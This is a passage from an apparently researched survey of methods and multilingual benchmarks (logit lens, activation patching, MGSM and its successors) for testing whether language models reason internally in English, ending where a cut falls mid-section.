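# Multilingual reasoning benchmarks for testing whether language models reason in a latent English

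## What "reasoning in latent English" means and what a test must distinguish

Many large language models are trained mostly on English text. In Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, English makes up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese 0.13%, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Such models can still answer questions in Chinese, and a common guess is that they work in English internally and then translate the answer. Users can do something similar deliberately by translating the question into English before the model solves it, which often improves results. Whether a model does this unprompted, in computation that does not appear in its output, is a separate question and much harder to test.

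*Latent English* means English-like content in a model's intermediate computation when neither the prompt nor the output is in English. Nobody can observe it directly. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat the internal language as a hidden variable that a test can only estimate, with no ground truth to check the estimate against. What a test can show therefore depends largely on the kind of indirect evidence it collects and on which rival explanations that evidence could rule out.

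### From text to prediction

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Llama 2). Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), but the split varies between models. A model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

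The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. Write $h_i^{(j)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$. Each layer adds a correction to what came before:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + \Delta_i^{(j)}$$

The layer computes the correction $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ only from the previous layer's states at position $i$ and all earlier positions. The state at the last token of a question can therefore contain information from the whole question, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from that state.

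The model turns a vector into a word with its output step, the *unembedding*. It normalises the final hidden state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

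Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output step early, to a state halfway up the stack. This is the *logit lens*:

$$P^{(j)}(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{(j)})\right)_t$$

Here $P^{(j)}(t)$ is the probability that the model would give to token $t$ if it had to answer at layer $j$. When Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 translate French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers before 花 at the end. But a token that leads at layer 10 may be gone by layer 20, and Lincroft and colleagues caution that information the model relies on may never surface as a top-ranked token. This can happen because each score is the product of the hidden state with one row of $U$, so any component of the state at right angles to all of those rows adds nothing to the scores, although later layers can still use it. This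 limits the lens as a test of *reasoning*, because it shows what the state implies about the next token and may miss quantities that the model needs for an intermediate calculation.

*Activation patching* changes a model's hidden states rather than only reading them. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt $S$ and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a target prompt $T$, replaces one state with a saved one, setting $h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$, and observes how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Using states from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, while using states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark. If a state from a correct run restores the correct behaviour in an incorrect run,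 the state was *sufficient* for that behaviour in that context. To test whether it was *necessary*, the researcher patches a state from the incorrect run into the correct one and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

### Four languages in one exchange

Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The prompt, the written reasoning and the final output can each be in a different language, and the hidden computation may resemble yet another language or none. Researchers can set the language of the written reasoning separately. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses English questions and places a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" just after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, which steers the model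 to continue in the language of the translation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, use the same method to keep the written steps in the language of the question.

The distinction matters because written steps are output, which the model generates token by token. If a model receives a question in Swahili and writes its reasoning in English, English in its middle layers is expected, because the model is about to write an English word. That case falls outside the definition of latent English. Written steps in Swahili also do not show that the computation behind them is Swahili-like. Written steps and internal computation can differ considerably. Liu and colleagues cut off the written reasoning at various points and forced an answer. On MGSM, a set of translated grade-school mathematics problems, their largest model got around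 a fifth right in several high-resource languages with no written steps.

### Four hypotheses and what they predict

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities: the model operates in a space centred on English, in one that belongs to no language, or in one specific to the language of the input. "Centred on English" can mean two different things, so there are four hypotheses.

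A hypothetical test question asks, in Chinese, for the opposite of 重 (heavy). The answer is 轻 (light in weight). The English word "light" can also mean bright, for which Chinese has a different word, 亮.

If the model uses a *lexical English pivot*, it internally forms the English word "light" and then translates it. If it uses an *English-biased concept space*, it forms the concept of low weight, which is not a word in any language, but the concept's vector lies closer to "light" than to 轻 because English dominated the training. If it uses a *language-neutral representation*, it encodes the same concept whatever the language of the question, and the vector lies no closer to one language's words than to another's. If it uses *separate pathways*, it handles the Chinese question in Chinese-specific states and would handle a German version in German-specific ones.

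A patching test adds a second question, in German, about the opposite of "groß" (big). The researcher copies the hidden states at "groß", from some layer upwards, into the position of 重 in the Chinese run. If the model can use them there, it should now answer 小 (small).

| Hypothesis | Logit lens, middle layers | Patching into the Chinese run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical English pivot | "light" leads, then 轻 takes over | 小 appears; states from English "big" work at least as well as German ones | Errors follow English words: 亮 (bright) where 轻 is right |
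| English-biased concept space | "light" ahead of 轻, but much of the state does not translate into token scores | 小 appears; English states have an edge | Better for languages and concepts close to English; weight and brightness stay distinct |
| Language-neutral representation | No language leads consistently | 小 appears equally well from any language, and from an average over several | Gaps arise only in reading the question or wording the answer |
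| Separate pathways | 轻 leads as soon as anything is legible | An average over several languages fails; a single German state works only if the model can convert German states into Chinese ones | Depends on how much training text each language had |

These are idealised predictions, and several of them overlap.

The logit lens hardly separates the two English hypotheses, since "light" comes first under both. The rest of the hidden state might separate them. If the state were an English word, it should resemble the states from which the model outputs English words. Wendler and colleagues favour concepts over words partly because most of the state in Llama 2's middle layers pointed away from the vocabulary. The lens may also exaggerate English. Bayazit and colleagues applied several methods to the same hidden states and found that the raw logit lens gave more weight to English than a method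 that compares the states' positions with clusters for each language. A lead for "light" is therefore weaker evidence against a neutral representation than the table suggests.

Patching has its own ambiguity. The answer 小 fits all three hypotheses on which languages share something, because even under a lexical pivot "groß" would have become "big" before the copy took place. It does not even exclude language-specific concepts. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, consider a model in which concept and language are always entangled, but which has a conversion routine for every pair of languages. Such a model would pass the German-to-Chinese test. Their way round this is to average. If the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of two parts, $z_C + z_\ell$, then the mean over $k$ languages is

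$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept survives intact. If the two are entangled, the mean is a blur of incompatible states, and no routine for a particular language pair fits it. Success with the average is good evidence that concept and language are separable. It is not evidence that the concept part is neutral, since $z_C$ could itself lie closer to English words. For that, the comparison between donor languages is more to the point: Schut and colleagues reason that in a universal space, vectors computed from any language should steer the model about equally well.

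Accuracy is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a lower score in Swahili than in English is compatible with every row of the table. The distinctive prediction is that a lexical pivot would confuse 轻 with 亮, but this is only a tendency, because later layers can attend to 重 and recover the intended sense.

Labels in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Schut and colleagues count the Llama 2 study as support for a language-agnostic space, but the study itself describes a concept space closer to English. One hypothesis also need not hold for a whole model. In several of the models that Schut and colleagues examined, nouns and verbs often surfaced in English first, while grammatical words mostly did not. English may even appear without any content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states from runs in which a model was translating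 into English. In the middle layers, these states switched the output to English equally well whether they came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. Information about the particular sentence became transferable only one layer later. If a test only counts English tokens in the middle layers, researchers could therefore mistake an output-language setting for English reasoning.

### Parallel items, and the limits of ordinary benchmarks

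*Parallel items* present the same problem, with the same solution, in several languages. They let a researcher vary the language without changing the content, which applies Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to choose prompts that differ only in the property under study. If the Chinese items come from a school examination and the English ones from a puzzle book, a difference between their hidden states could reflect topic, length or difficulty as easily as language.

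Parallel translations also make a useful control possible. Qian and Scherrer used Belebele, a reading test with four options per question and versions in many languages, and selected questions that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, got right in one language and wrong in another. They copied the state at the last token of the successful run into the failing one. When the state came from the same question, accuracy on these items was 0.22 with layer 16 patched and 0.71 with layer 17 patched. When it came from a different question, accuracy stayed near 0.26, about what guessing would give. Without a known counterpart for each item, researchers couldn't tell whether the patch transferred the answer or gave a general boost that any successful run might supply. All this assumes that the translations are equivalent, which a researcher has to check.

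Parallel items are not enough. Most multilingual benchmarks are designed to score final answers, and an item that does this well can still be nearly useless for identifying an internal language. For example, the correct answer to an MGSM problem is the same numeral in all eleven versions. Liu and colleagues could therefore use the logit lens to track when the answer emerged in each language, but a decoded "18" doesn't show whether the model was using English or Swahili. They also measured how closely hidden states for other languages resembled those for English. Because two states may be alike only because both lead to the same correct number, they compared problems that the model solved with problems that it failed. A famous benchmark may also have leaked into the training text, in which case an early correct answer could be recall rather than computation.

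Answers in words raise different problems. Wendler and colleagues require that the next token be obvious from the prompt and belong unambiguously to one language. The first requirement rules out most open-ended questions, because a model might begin a correct reply in many ways, leaving no obvious position to examine. Ordinary text often fails the second. For example, "an" is a common token in English, French and German, and "water" is both English and Dutch. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, could report only English against non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

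Researchers have therefore built small word tasks that meet both conditions, such as translating a noun, repeating it or filling a gap in a sentence. Their results are easier to interpret, but the tasks are shallower. Wendler and colleagues call their own tasks toy-like, and translating "flower" into Chinese involves little that anyone would ordinarily call reasoning.

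## Choosing a translated problem set: MGSM and its successors

Translating "flower" takes no calculation, so studying multi-step reasoning requires longer problems. Most researchers take them from an existing benchmark, usually MGSM. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced MGSM to measure how well large models solve arithmetic word problems in languages other than English. The study scored outputs and did not examine hidden states, so some of its design choices do not suit research that reads or changes those states.

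### How Shi and colleagues built MGSM

MGSM's problems come from GSM8K, an English set of grade-school word problems from 2021. Shi and colleagues took the first 250 problems in its official test set. Each takes two to eight steps in the official solutions. The ten target languages are Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Some of these have a lot of training text and others have hardly any. PaLM-540B, the Google model that did best in their tests, was trained on text that was 3.5% German and 0.005% Swahili.

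Paid professionals translated the problems, with one person for most languages, two each for Chinese and German, three for Russian and five for Thai. All were native speakers with at least two years of professional experience, and all signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The agency had another translator check a random sample, and it compared the wording with the output of popular translation programs. Some errors remained, and a corrected version, MGSM-Rev2, now exists.

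Shi and colleagues use the following problem as a worked example in their prompts. The 250 test problems are of the same kind.

| German | English |
|---|---|
| Roger hat 5 Tennisbälle. | Roger has 5 tennis balls. |
| Er kauft noch 2 Dosen Tennisbälle. | He buys 2 more cans of tennis balls. |
| In jeder Dose sind 3 Tennisbälle. | Each can has 3 tennis balls. |
| Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt? | How many tennis balls does he have now? |
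| 11 | 11 |

### What the design offers an internals study, and what it lacks

The German and English versions have the same solution: 2 × 3 = 6, then 5 + 6 = 11. A researcher knows in advance which numbers a correct computation should produce in either language. Because the answer is a single number, a short program can mark each run right or wrong.

The drawback, again, is that a decoded 11 doesn't indicate a language. Shi and colleagues kept Arabic numerals in all versions to make prediction across languages easier, and they suggest that later work could use each script's own digits. That would help with Bengali, Telugu and Thai, which have their own digits, although models have probably seen fewer calculations in those digits and might do worse. It would change nothing for German, French, Spanish, Swahili and Russian. Number words such as "elf" and "eleven" do indicate a language, but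 the words for larger numbers usually take several tokens.

MGSM also has only 250 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Even fewer items are usable if a study needs correct runs in two languages. When PaLM-540B had to answer without writing any steps, the condition closest to purely internal reasoning, it solved 22.0% of the problems in English (55 items) and 15.6% in Swahili (39 items). At most 39 problems could therefore have correct runs in both languages.

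Finally, the data are old and public, so the risk of leakage is high. Even a model that has never seen the MGSM problems may have trained on similar ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning*, had ChatGPT translate the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training portion and their worked solutions into nine languages, then fine-tuned Llama models on them. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on the Swahili portion of MGSM rose from 5.2% to 39.2%. Training on the same problems in English and nine other languages might also make the hidden states for those languages more similar, and that similarity is a large part of what an internals study tries to measure. Developers do not always disclose such training. Template-based sets such as Multilingual GSM-Symbolic generate new variants of a problem, which addresses memorisation but not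 the effects of training on similar problems.

### The alternatives

Two later benchmarks keep MGSM's problems and add languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo et al., 2024) includes AfriMGSM, for which professional translators put all 250 problems into African languages such as Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu. *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) extends MGSM to Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Serbian and Vietnamese. It also includes translations of GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

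MSVAMP is easier than MGSM. Chen and colleagues made it as a second test for their fine-tuned models. They used Google Translate to translate 1,000 simple arithmetic problems from SVAMP, an English set, and had native speakers review the output. GPT-4 averaged 73.0% on MSVAMP and 62.5% on MGSM. In English it scored 80% on both, so MSVAMP was easier for GPT-4 only in the other languages, perhaps because MSVAMP's questions are simpler to read.

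Several groups have instead translated competition mathematics. A common source is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school pupils in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The Multilingual AIME that Liu and colleagues used alongside MGSM consists of the 2024 and 2025 examinations in MGSM's eleven languages. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) assembles Multilingual Competition Level Math (MCLM) from four subsets. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges 500 problems in four levels, from school arithmetic to olympiads and research mathematics. MMATH, which *LANG* (2026) uses as a test set, has 374 problems in ten languages. Of these problems, 311 come from MATH-500, an English collection of competition problems.

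XCOPA (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) is the only one of these sets that contains no mathematics or science. Its items are short, translated questions about cause and effect. In a typical item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she pours milk in the bowl or loses her appetite as a result.

| Set | Languages | Items per language and difficulty | Answer | Translation | Main drawback for internals work |
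|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 11 | 250, grade school | Number | Professional translators | Old, public, easy for strong models |
| AfriMGSM | 15 to 17 African languages (the paper's counts vary) | The same 250 | Number | Professional translators; from French for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof | Small models fail most items |
| BenchMAX, mathematics | 17 | The same 250 | Number | For the six new languages, machine translation and three native editors | As for MGSM |
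| BenchMAX, science | 17 | 448, expert level | Option letter | Machine translation and three native editors | Small models score at chance |
| MSVAMP | 10 | 1,000, easier than MGSM | Number | Google Translate, native-speaker review | Little reasoning per item |
| MCLM, translated subsets | 55 | 100 from MATH-500, 30 from AIME | Number | GPT-4o | Nobody corrected the wording |
| MCLM, international olympiad | 38 | 22–27, very hard | Varied | Official human translations | Too few items |
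| MCLM, national and regional olympiads | 11 | 28–31, very hard | Varied | None | Items are not parallel |
| PolyMath | 18 | 125 at each of four levels | Numbers, expressions, sets and others | GPT-4o drafts that language experts corrected | Half the text is formulas above the lowest level |
| Multilingual AIME | 11 | Two years of AIME, hard | Whole number | From English | Few correct answers without long written reasoning |
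| XCOPA | 11, plus the English original | 500, one causal inference | One of two sentences | One translator per language | Guessing succeeds half the time |

MCLM covers 55 languages only in the two subsets that GPT-4o translated. Its national and regional olympiad problems differ from everything else in the table because people wrote them in eleven languages for different contests, so they are not parallel items. They could still serve as a check. If a result from translated items disappeared on problems that never existed in English, the translations would be the likely cause.

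Wang and colleagues make clear that PolyMath's originals are all in English and its other versions are translations, though secondary descriptions disagree with one another on this point. GPT-4o drafted the translations, mathematicians listed the terms that each one had to get right, and language experts then corrected the drafts. The lowest level reuses 125 MGSM problems, for which most of the translations already existed. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes the process in the same way.

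Those experts' corrections also give reason to doubt MCLM's translations. Above the lowest level, they found errors that affected the meaning in at most 1.6% of GPT-4o's French drafts but in 15% to 20% of its Swahili ones. Son and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and then checked that the answers and equations had not changed, but that check would miss a mistranslated term in the text. If MCLM's Swahili problems have a similar error rate, part of any gap between Swahili and French comes from mistranslated questions, and the hidden states for those questions come from a model working on the wrong problem.

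Harder mathematics problems also contain less language. When Wang and colleagues removed the formulas from PolyMath problems, 97% of the text remained at the lowest level, 44% at the second and about 55% at the two highest. A formula looks much the same in Thai and in German, so hidden states for the two versions may resemble each other because the inputs do. Greater similarity on harder problems therefore may not show that representations have become more language-neutral. The lowest level doesn't have this confound, and neither do MGSM and its extensions.

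XCOPA looks attractive because its answers are words. But each answer is a whole sentence, which gives the logit lens no single token to look for, and if the model replies with "1" or "2" instead, the answer is once more a numeral. Translators could also replace unfamiliar things, so that a faucet became a pipe in Tamil and Haitian Creole, and the versions are not always exact counterparts. The two-way choice causes a further difficulty. In Shi and colleagues' tests, PaLM-540B got 61.0% of the Quechua items right when it answered directly. Suppose that it knew the answer to a share $k$ of them and guessed the rest:

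$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.61, \qquad k = 0.22$$

The other 39 points, nearly two thirds of the model's correct answers, would be lucky guesses. A researcher who collected hidden states from the correct runs would mostly get states from runs in which the model hadn't worked out the answer. On MGSM, by contrast, a blind guess is almost never correct.

### Sets that are too easy or too hard

MGSM was hard when it appeared. PaLM-540B averaged 55.0% over the eleven languages in its best setting, which used Google Translate to put the questions into English first. By early 2025, Son and colleagues had listed six models scoring between 78% and 89% and called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. On PolyMath's lowest level, several 2025 models averaged about 91% over 18 languages without an extended reasoning phase, and their English scores reached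 97.6%.

Those figures come from strong models that write out their steps. Researchers who study a model's internals need access to its weights, and they often pick a small model. In *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. When it reasoned in the language of the question, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 80.7% of MGSM in Spanish and 16.0% in Swahili. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 91.6% and 68.0%. These scores count only responses in the requested language. For the small model, MGSM was getting easy in Spanish but was still very hard in Swahili. Banning written steps makes at least as much difference. Liu and colleagues' largest model solved only about a fifth of the problems without them, so MGSM is far from saturated as a test of silent reasoning.

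How much a ceiling hurts depends on the design of the study. Some studies need contrasts, that is, items that the model gets right in one language and wrong in another. Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment on reading questions was of this kind. The supply of such items depends on accuracy and on whether the model tends to solve the same problems in both languages. Son and colleagues measure this second quantity with Fleiss' kappa:

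$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

With two languages, $\bar{P}$ is the share of problems on which they agree (both right or both wrong), and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share on which they would agree if success in one had nothing to do with success in the other. A kappa of 1 means that the model solves exactly the same problems in both languages, and 0 means that the overlap is no greater than chance. If accuracy is $p$ in both languages, it follows that

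$$\text{right in only one language} = 2p(1-p)(1-\kappa)$$

$$\text{right in both languages} = p^2 + \kappa\, p(1-p)$$

With 250 items and a kappa of 0.5 between two languages, a model that is 50% accurate in each gets about 62 items right in only one language. At 95% accuracy there are about 12 such items, and some of those will have a faulty translation or answer key, so a patching experiment on them would show very little.

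A high score helps other studies that need only correct runs, such as those that follow how the answer forms in each language. At 90% accuracy and the same kappa, the model solves about 214 of the 250 problems in both languages, compared with 94 at 50% accuracy. But if the problems are very easy for the model, the answer may be present from early on, leaving no intermediate calculation to observe.

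A set that is too hard is a problem for both designs. At 5% accuracy, contrasts are as scarce as at 95%, and the model solves hardly any problems in both languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* leaves out PolyMath's top level because accuracy there was uniformly too low to compare languages meaningfully. On BenchMAX's science questions, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 21% and 28%, while guessing among four options gives 25%. Silent reasoning may also not occur on hard problems. Liu and colleagues score how often a model can give the right answer before its written steps contain it. For a 7-billion-parameter model answering English questions, this score fell from 0.38 on MGSM to 0.03 on AIME.

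Failures on a hard set may also have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got 7.2% of AfriMGSM right, about 18 problems per language. The score rose to 30.1% when Adelani and colleagues machine-translated the questions into English first, so much of the difficulty lay in reading the questions. Comparing this model's hidden states for solved and failed problems might mainly show whether it had understood the text, which reveals little about the language in which it calculates.

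### Criteria for choosing

The relevant accuracy is that of the model under study, in each language and under the exact conditions of the experiment, and a small pilot run is enough to measure it. Published scores are a poor substitute because they usually come from other models that write out their steps. For a study that needs contrasting items, accuracy between about 30% and 70% in both languages works well, since the formula above still gives 84% of the maximum number of such items at either end of that range. In Lim and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 65% on MGSM, 45% on MATH-500 and 24% on PolyMath with written steps. For a model of that size, MATH-500 is a reasonable choice if the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, and MGSM is a reasonable choice if it isn't.

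The pilot also yields the kappa and an estimate of how many usable items will remain. MSVAMP starts with by far the most items, and a 30-item AIME subset is too small for almost any design. Researchers can pool sets to get more items, but only if they compare versions of the same problem, because mixing easy Swahili items with hard German ones would undo the benefit of parallel versions.

For low-resource languages, translation quality should matter more than the number of languages. MGSM covers Swahili, Telugu and Bengali with human translations, and AfriMGSM is the obvious source for other African languages, provided the model is competent in them. Anyone who uses MCLM's machine-translated subsets in a low-resource language should have a native speaker check the items first, which is manageable for 130 problems.

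Numeric answers are enough to show that German and Swahili versions of a problem pass through similar states, or that a state from one helps with the other. But a number doesn't identify a language, so to show that the shared state is English, a researcher has to look at the words within the problem or add a separate task with answers in words.

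## Comparing accuracy when the model reasons in English and in the question's language

The easiest test of latent English to run uses only the model's written output. Researchers give the model the same problems, change the language of the question or of the written steps, and compare the scores. This works even on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. Whether the scores are evidence about those states depends on what else could produce the same pattern.

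### Four ways to pose a problem

*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* compared four conditions on MGSM. In each one, the prompt opens with a few solved examples, usually six, that show the model which format to follow. For the German tennis-ball problem, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | Question | Written steps | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|---|
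| Direct answer | German | None | "Antwort: 11" |
| Native-language chain of thought | German | German | "2 Dosen von jeweils 3 Tennisbällen macht 6 Tennisbälle", then the sum |
| English chain of thought | German | English | "2 cans of 3 tennis balls each is 6 tennis balls", then the sum |
| Translation into English | English, from Google Translate | English | The same English steps |

The 2022 results for PaLM-540B and for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same period, were as follows (per cent correct):

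| | Direct | Native steps | English steps | Translated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, average | 18.6 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| PaLM-540B, Thai | 16.8 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| PaLM-540B, Japanese | 16.0 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| PaLM-540B, Swahili | 15.6 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3, average | 11.7 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3, Telugu | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 42.8 |

Whether PaLM wrote out reasoning steps affected its accuracy far more than which language it wrote them in. The averages include English questions, for which the last three conditions are identical. Excluding English, accuracy averaged 46.7% with steps in the question's language and 50.1% with steps in English. Steps in the question's language did better in Thai by eight problems out of 250 and in Chinese by two, but gaps that small could easily be chance. English steps did better by 24 problems in Japanese and 23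 in Swahili, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The language of the example questions can matter more than the language of the reasoning steps. When Shi and colleagues replaced the native-language example questions with English ones and kept the steps in English, PaLM's average fell from 51.3% to 34.7%, and its Thai score from 49.6% to 17.2%. A fair comparison therefore keeps the example questions fixed and changes only the language of their solutions. It also needs a condition with steps in the question's language, which the XCOPA test lacked. The researchers compared only direct answers (83.7%) with English steps (89.9%), so the gain could have come from using English or from writing steps in any language.

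Translating the question with Google Translate adds an outside system that may handle the language better than the model does. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed that advantage by having each model translate the question itself and then solve the translated question. Average accuracy over five tasks rose for all seven models in their main comparison. The average for the largest model, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, rose from 43.1% to 46.6%, though its accuracy on MGSM rose by only 0.8 points.

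Newer models do not always score higher when they reason in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tests the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MGSM with eight solved examples. The model averaged 74.1% when reasoning in the question's language and 73.5% when reasoning in English. It scored higher with the question's language in six of the ten non-English languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and the two scores never differed by more than two points in any language.

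### Forcing the language of the trace

*Reasoning models* are trained to write a long chain of thought, the *trace*, before answering. Many write it in English whatever the language of the question, so a comparison first has to control the language of the trace. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried two methods on six open models. One method simply told the model to think in a given language. The other, which Liu and colleagues also used, started the trace with a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language.

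They used MGSM and machine-translated questions from AIME and GPQA. The table gives their results for two 32-billion-parameter models, Skywork-OR1 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger R1 model. Each cell gives the result with the plain instruction first and the result with the prefix second.

| Model | Problems | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
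| R1-distilled | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1-distilled | GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1-distilled | MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Using a prefix to control the trace language lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on the hard sets and changed it little on MGSM. Accuracy rose only for the R1-distilled model on MGSM, which is not much of an exception because 94% of its traces were already in the requested language. The averages appear to cover every pairing of question language and trace language, including cases such as a Thai question with a Swahili trace, so they do not directly measure how much accuracy a Thai user loses when the model reasons in Thai.

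Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*. They used the same kind of prefix to force six open reasoning models to think in either English or the question's language, and ran every condition four times. On MGSM, the English advantage was small for high-resource languages and larger for low-resource ones. The advantage was much larger on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which they had translated into Danish and five Indian languages, and it was smallest for Danish.

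Developers can also train a model to reason in a particular language. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on 100 examples in Thai or Telugu. Nearly all its traces were then in that language, but accuracy fell, and using 250 examples recovered it only marginally. Larger-scale training has worked better. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training favours the better ones, with an added reward for reasoning either in English or in the training language. In languages seen during training, the models rewarded for reasoning in English scored on average only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than those rewarded for using the training language. In a similar experiment, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese, and it at best matched strong models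 that reason in English.

Models don't always reason in the requested language, so accuracy alone doesn't show which language they used. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether the answer is right, whether the trace is in the requested language, and whether the final reply is. For example, OLMo-3-7B-Think rarely kept its traces in Chinese on Chinese PolyMath problems at any level of difficulty, so a researcher who reported only its accuracy might mistake English reasoning for Chinese reasoning.

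### When English reasoning loses the question

A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question must get the meaning across first. In an example from Saji and colleagues, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, he does the same in return, and a page takes him six minutes. The right answer is three hours:

$$3 \times 2 \times 5 \times 6 = 180 \text{ minutes}$$

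Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B got this question right when it reasoned in Hindi. When it reasoned in English, it translated the key sentence as "he sends 2 letters", leaving out "to each of them", and answered two hours.

Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the reasoning model had omitted or mistranslated part of the question in English traces that ended in a wrong answer. On MGSM, GPT-4o-mini flagged 77% of the wrong answers to questions in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, the shares ranged from 33% to 44%.

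These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. A model with 90% accuracy on MGSM would make 25 errors, and 77% of those is about 19. The judge is also fairly noisy. It agreed with native speakers on 77% of 150 sampled cases, where chance would produce about half. More importantly, it was given only the question and the English trace, so it could detect a mistranslation but couldn't establish that reasoning in the original language would have avoided the error. That would require a comparable count of misreadings in the native-language traces, which the study doesn't have.

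A model that reasons in English can still use the question's original wording. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* describes this pattern in s1, a set of Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning examples. Given a Japanese problem about rolls of fibre for a robe, s1 writes in English but quotes the Japanese phrases and works out what the Japanese word for "that" refers to. So a trace that a language detector labels as English can still involve close reading of Japanese.

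### From "scores higher" to "computes in English"

Early results on MGSM encouraged the idea that models use English as a pivot for complex reasoning. A lexical English pivot would give reasoning in English an advantage. If a model forms each step in English words, then to reason in Swahili it must translate each step out of English and back into English when it reads the step, and each translation could introduce an error.

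An accuracy gap in favour of English is also compatible with the other hypotheses, since the model may word its Swahili steps less well or have had less practice in Swahili. If an English advantage is 90% likely under a pivot and 80% likely under a neutral representation, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the pivot by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely helps to distinguish the two. Finding no gap is equally weak evidence against a pivot, because a model like Qwen2.5, which did equally well with native-language and English steps, could still have an English pivot and translate fluently.

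Three rival explanations account for much of the data, and researchers can test them to some extent.

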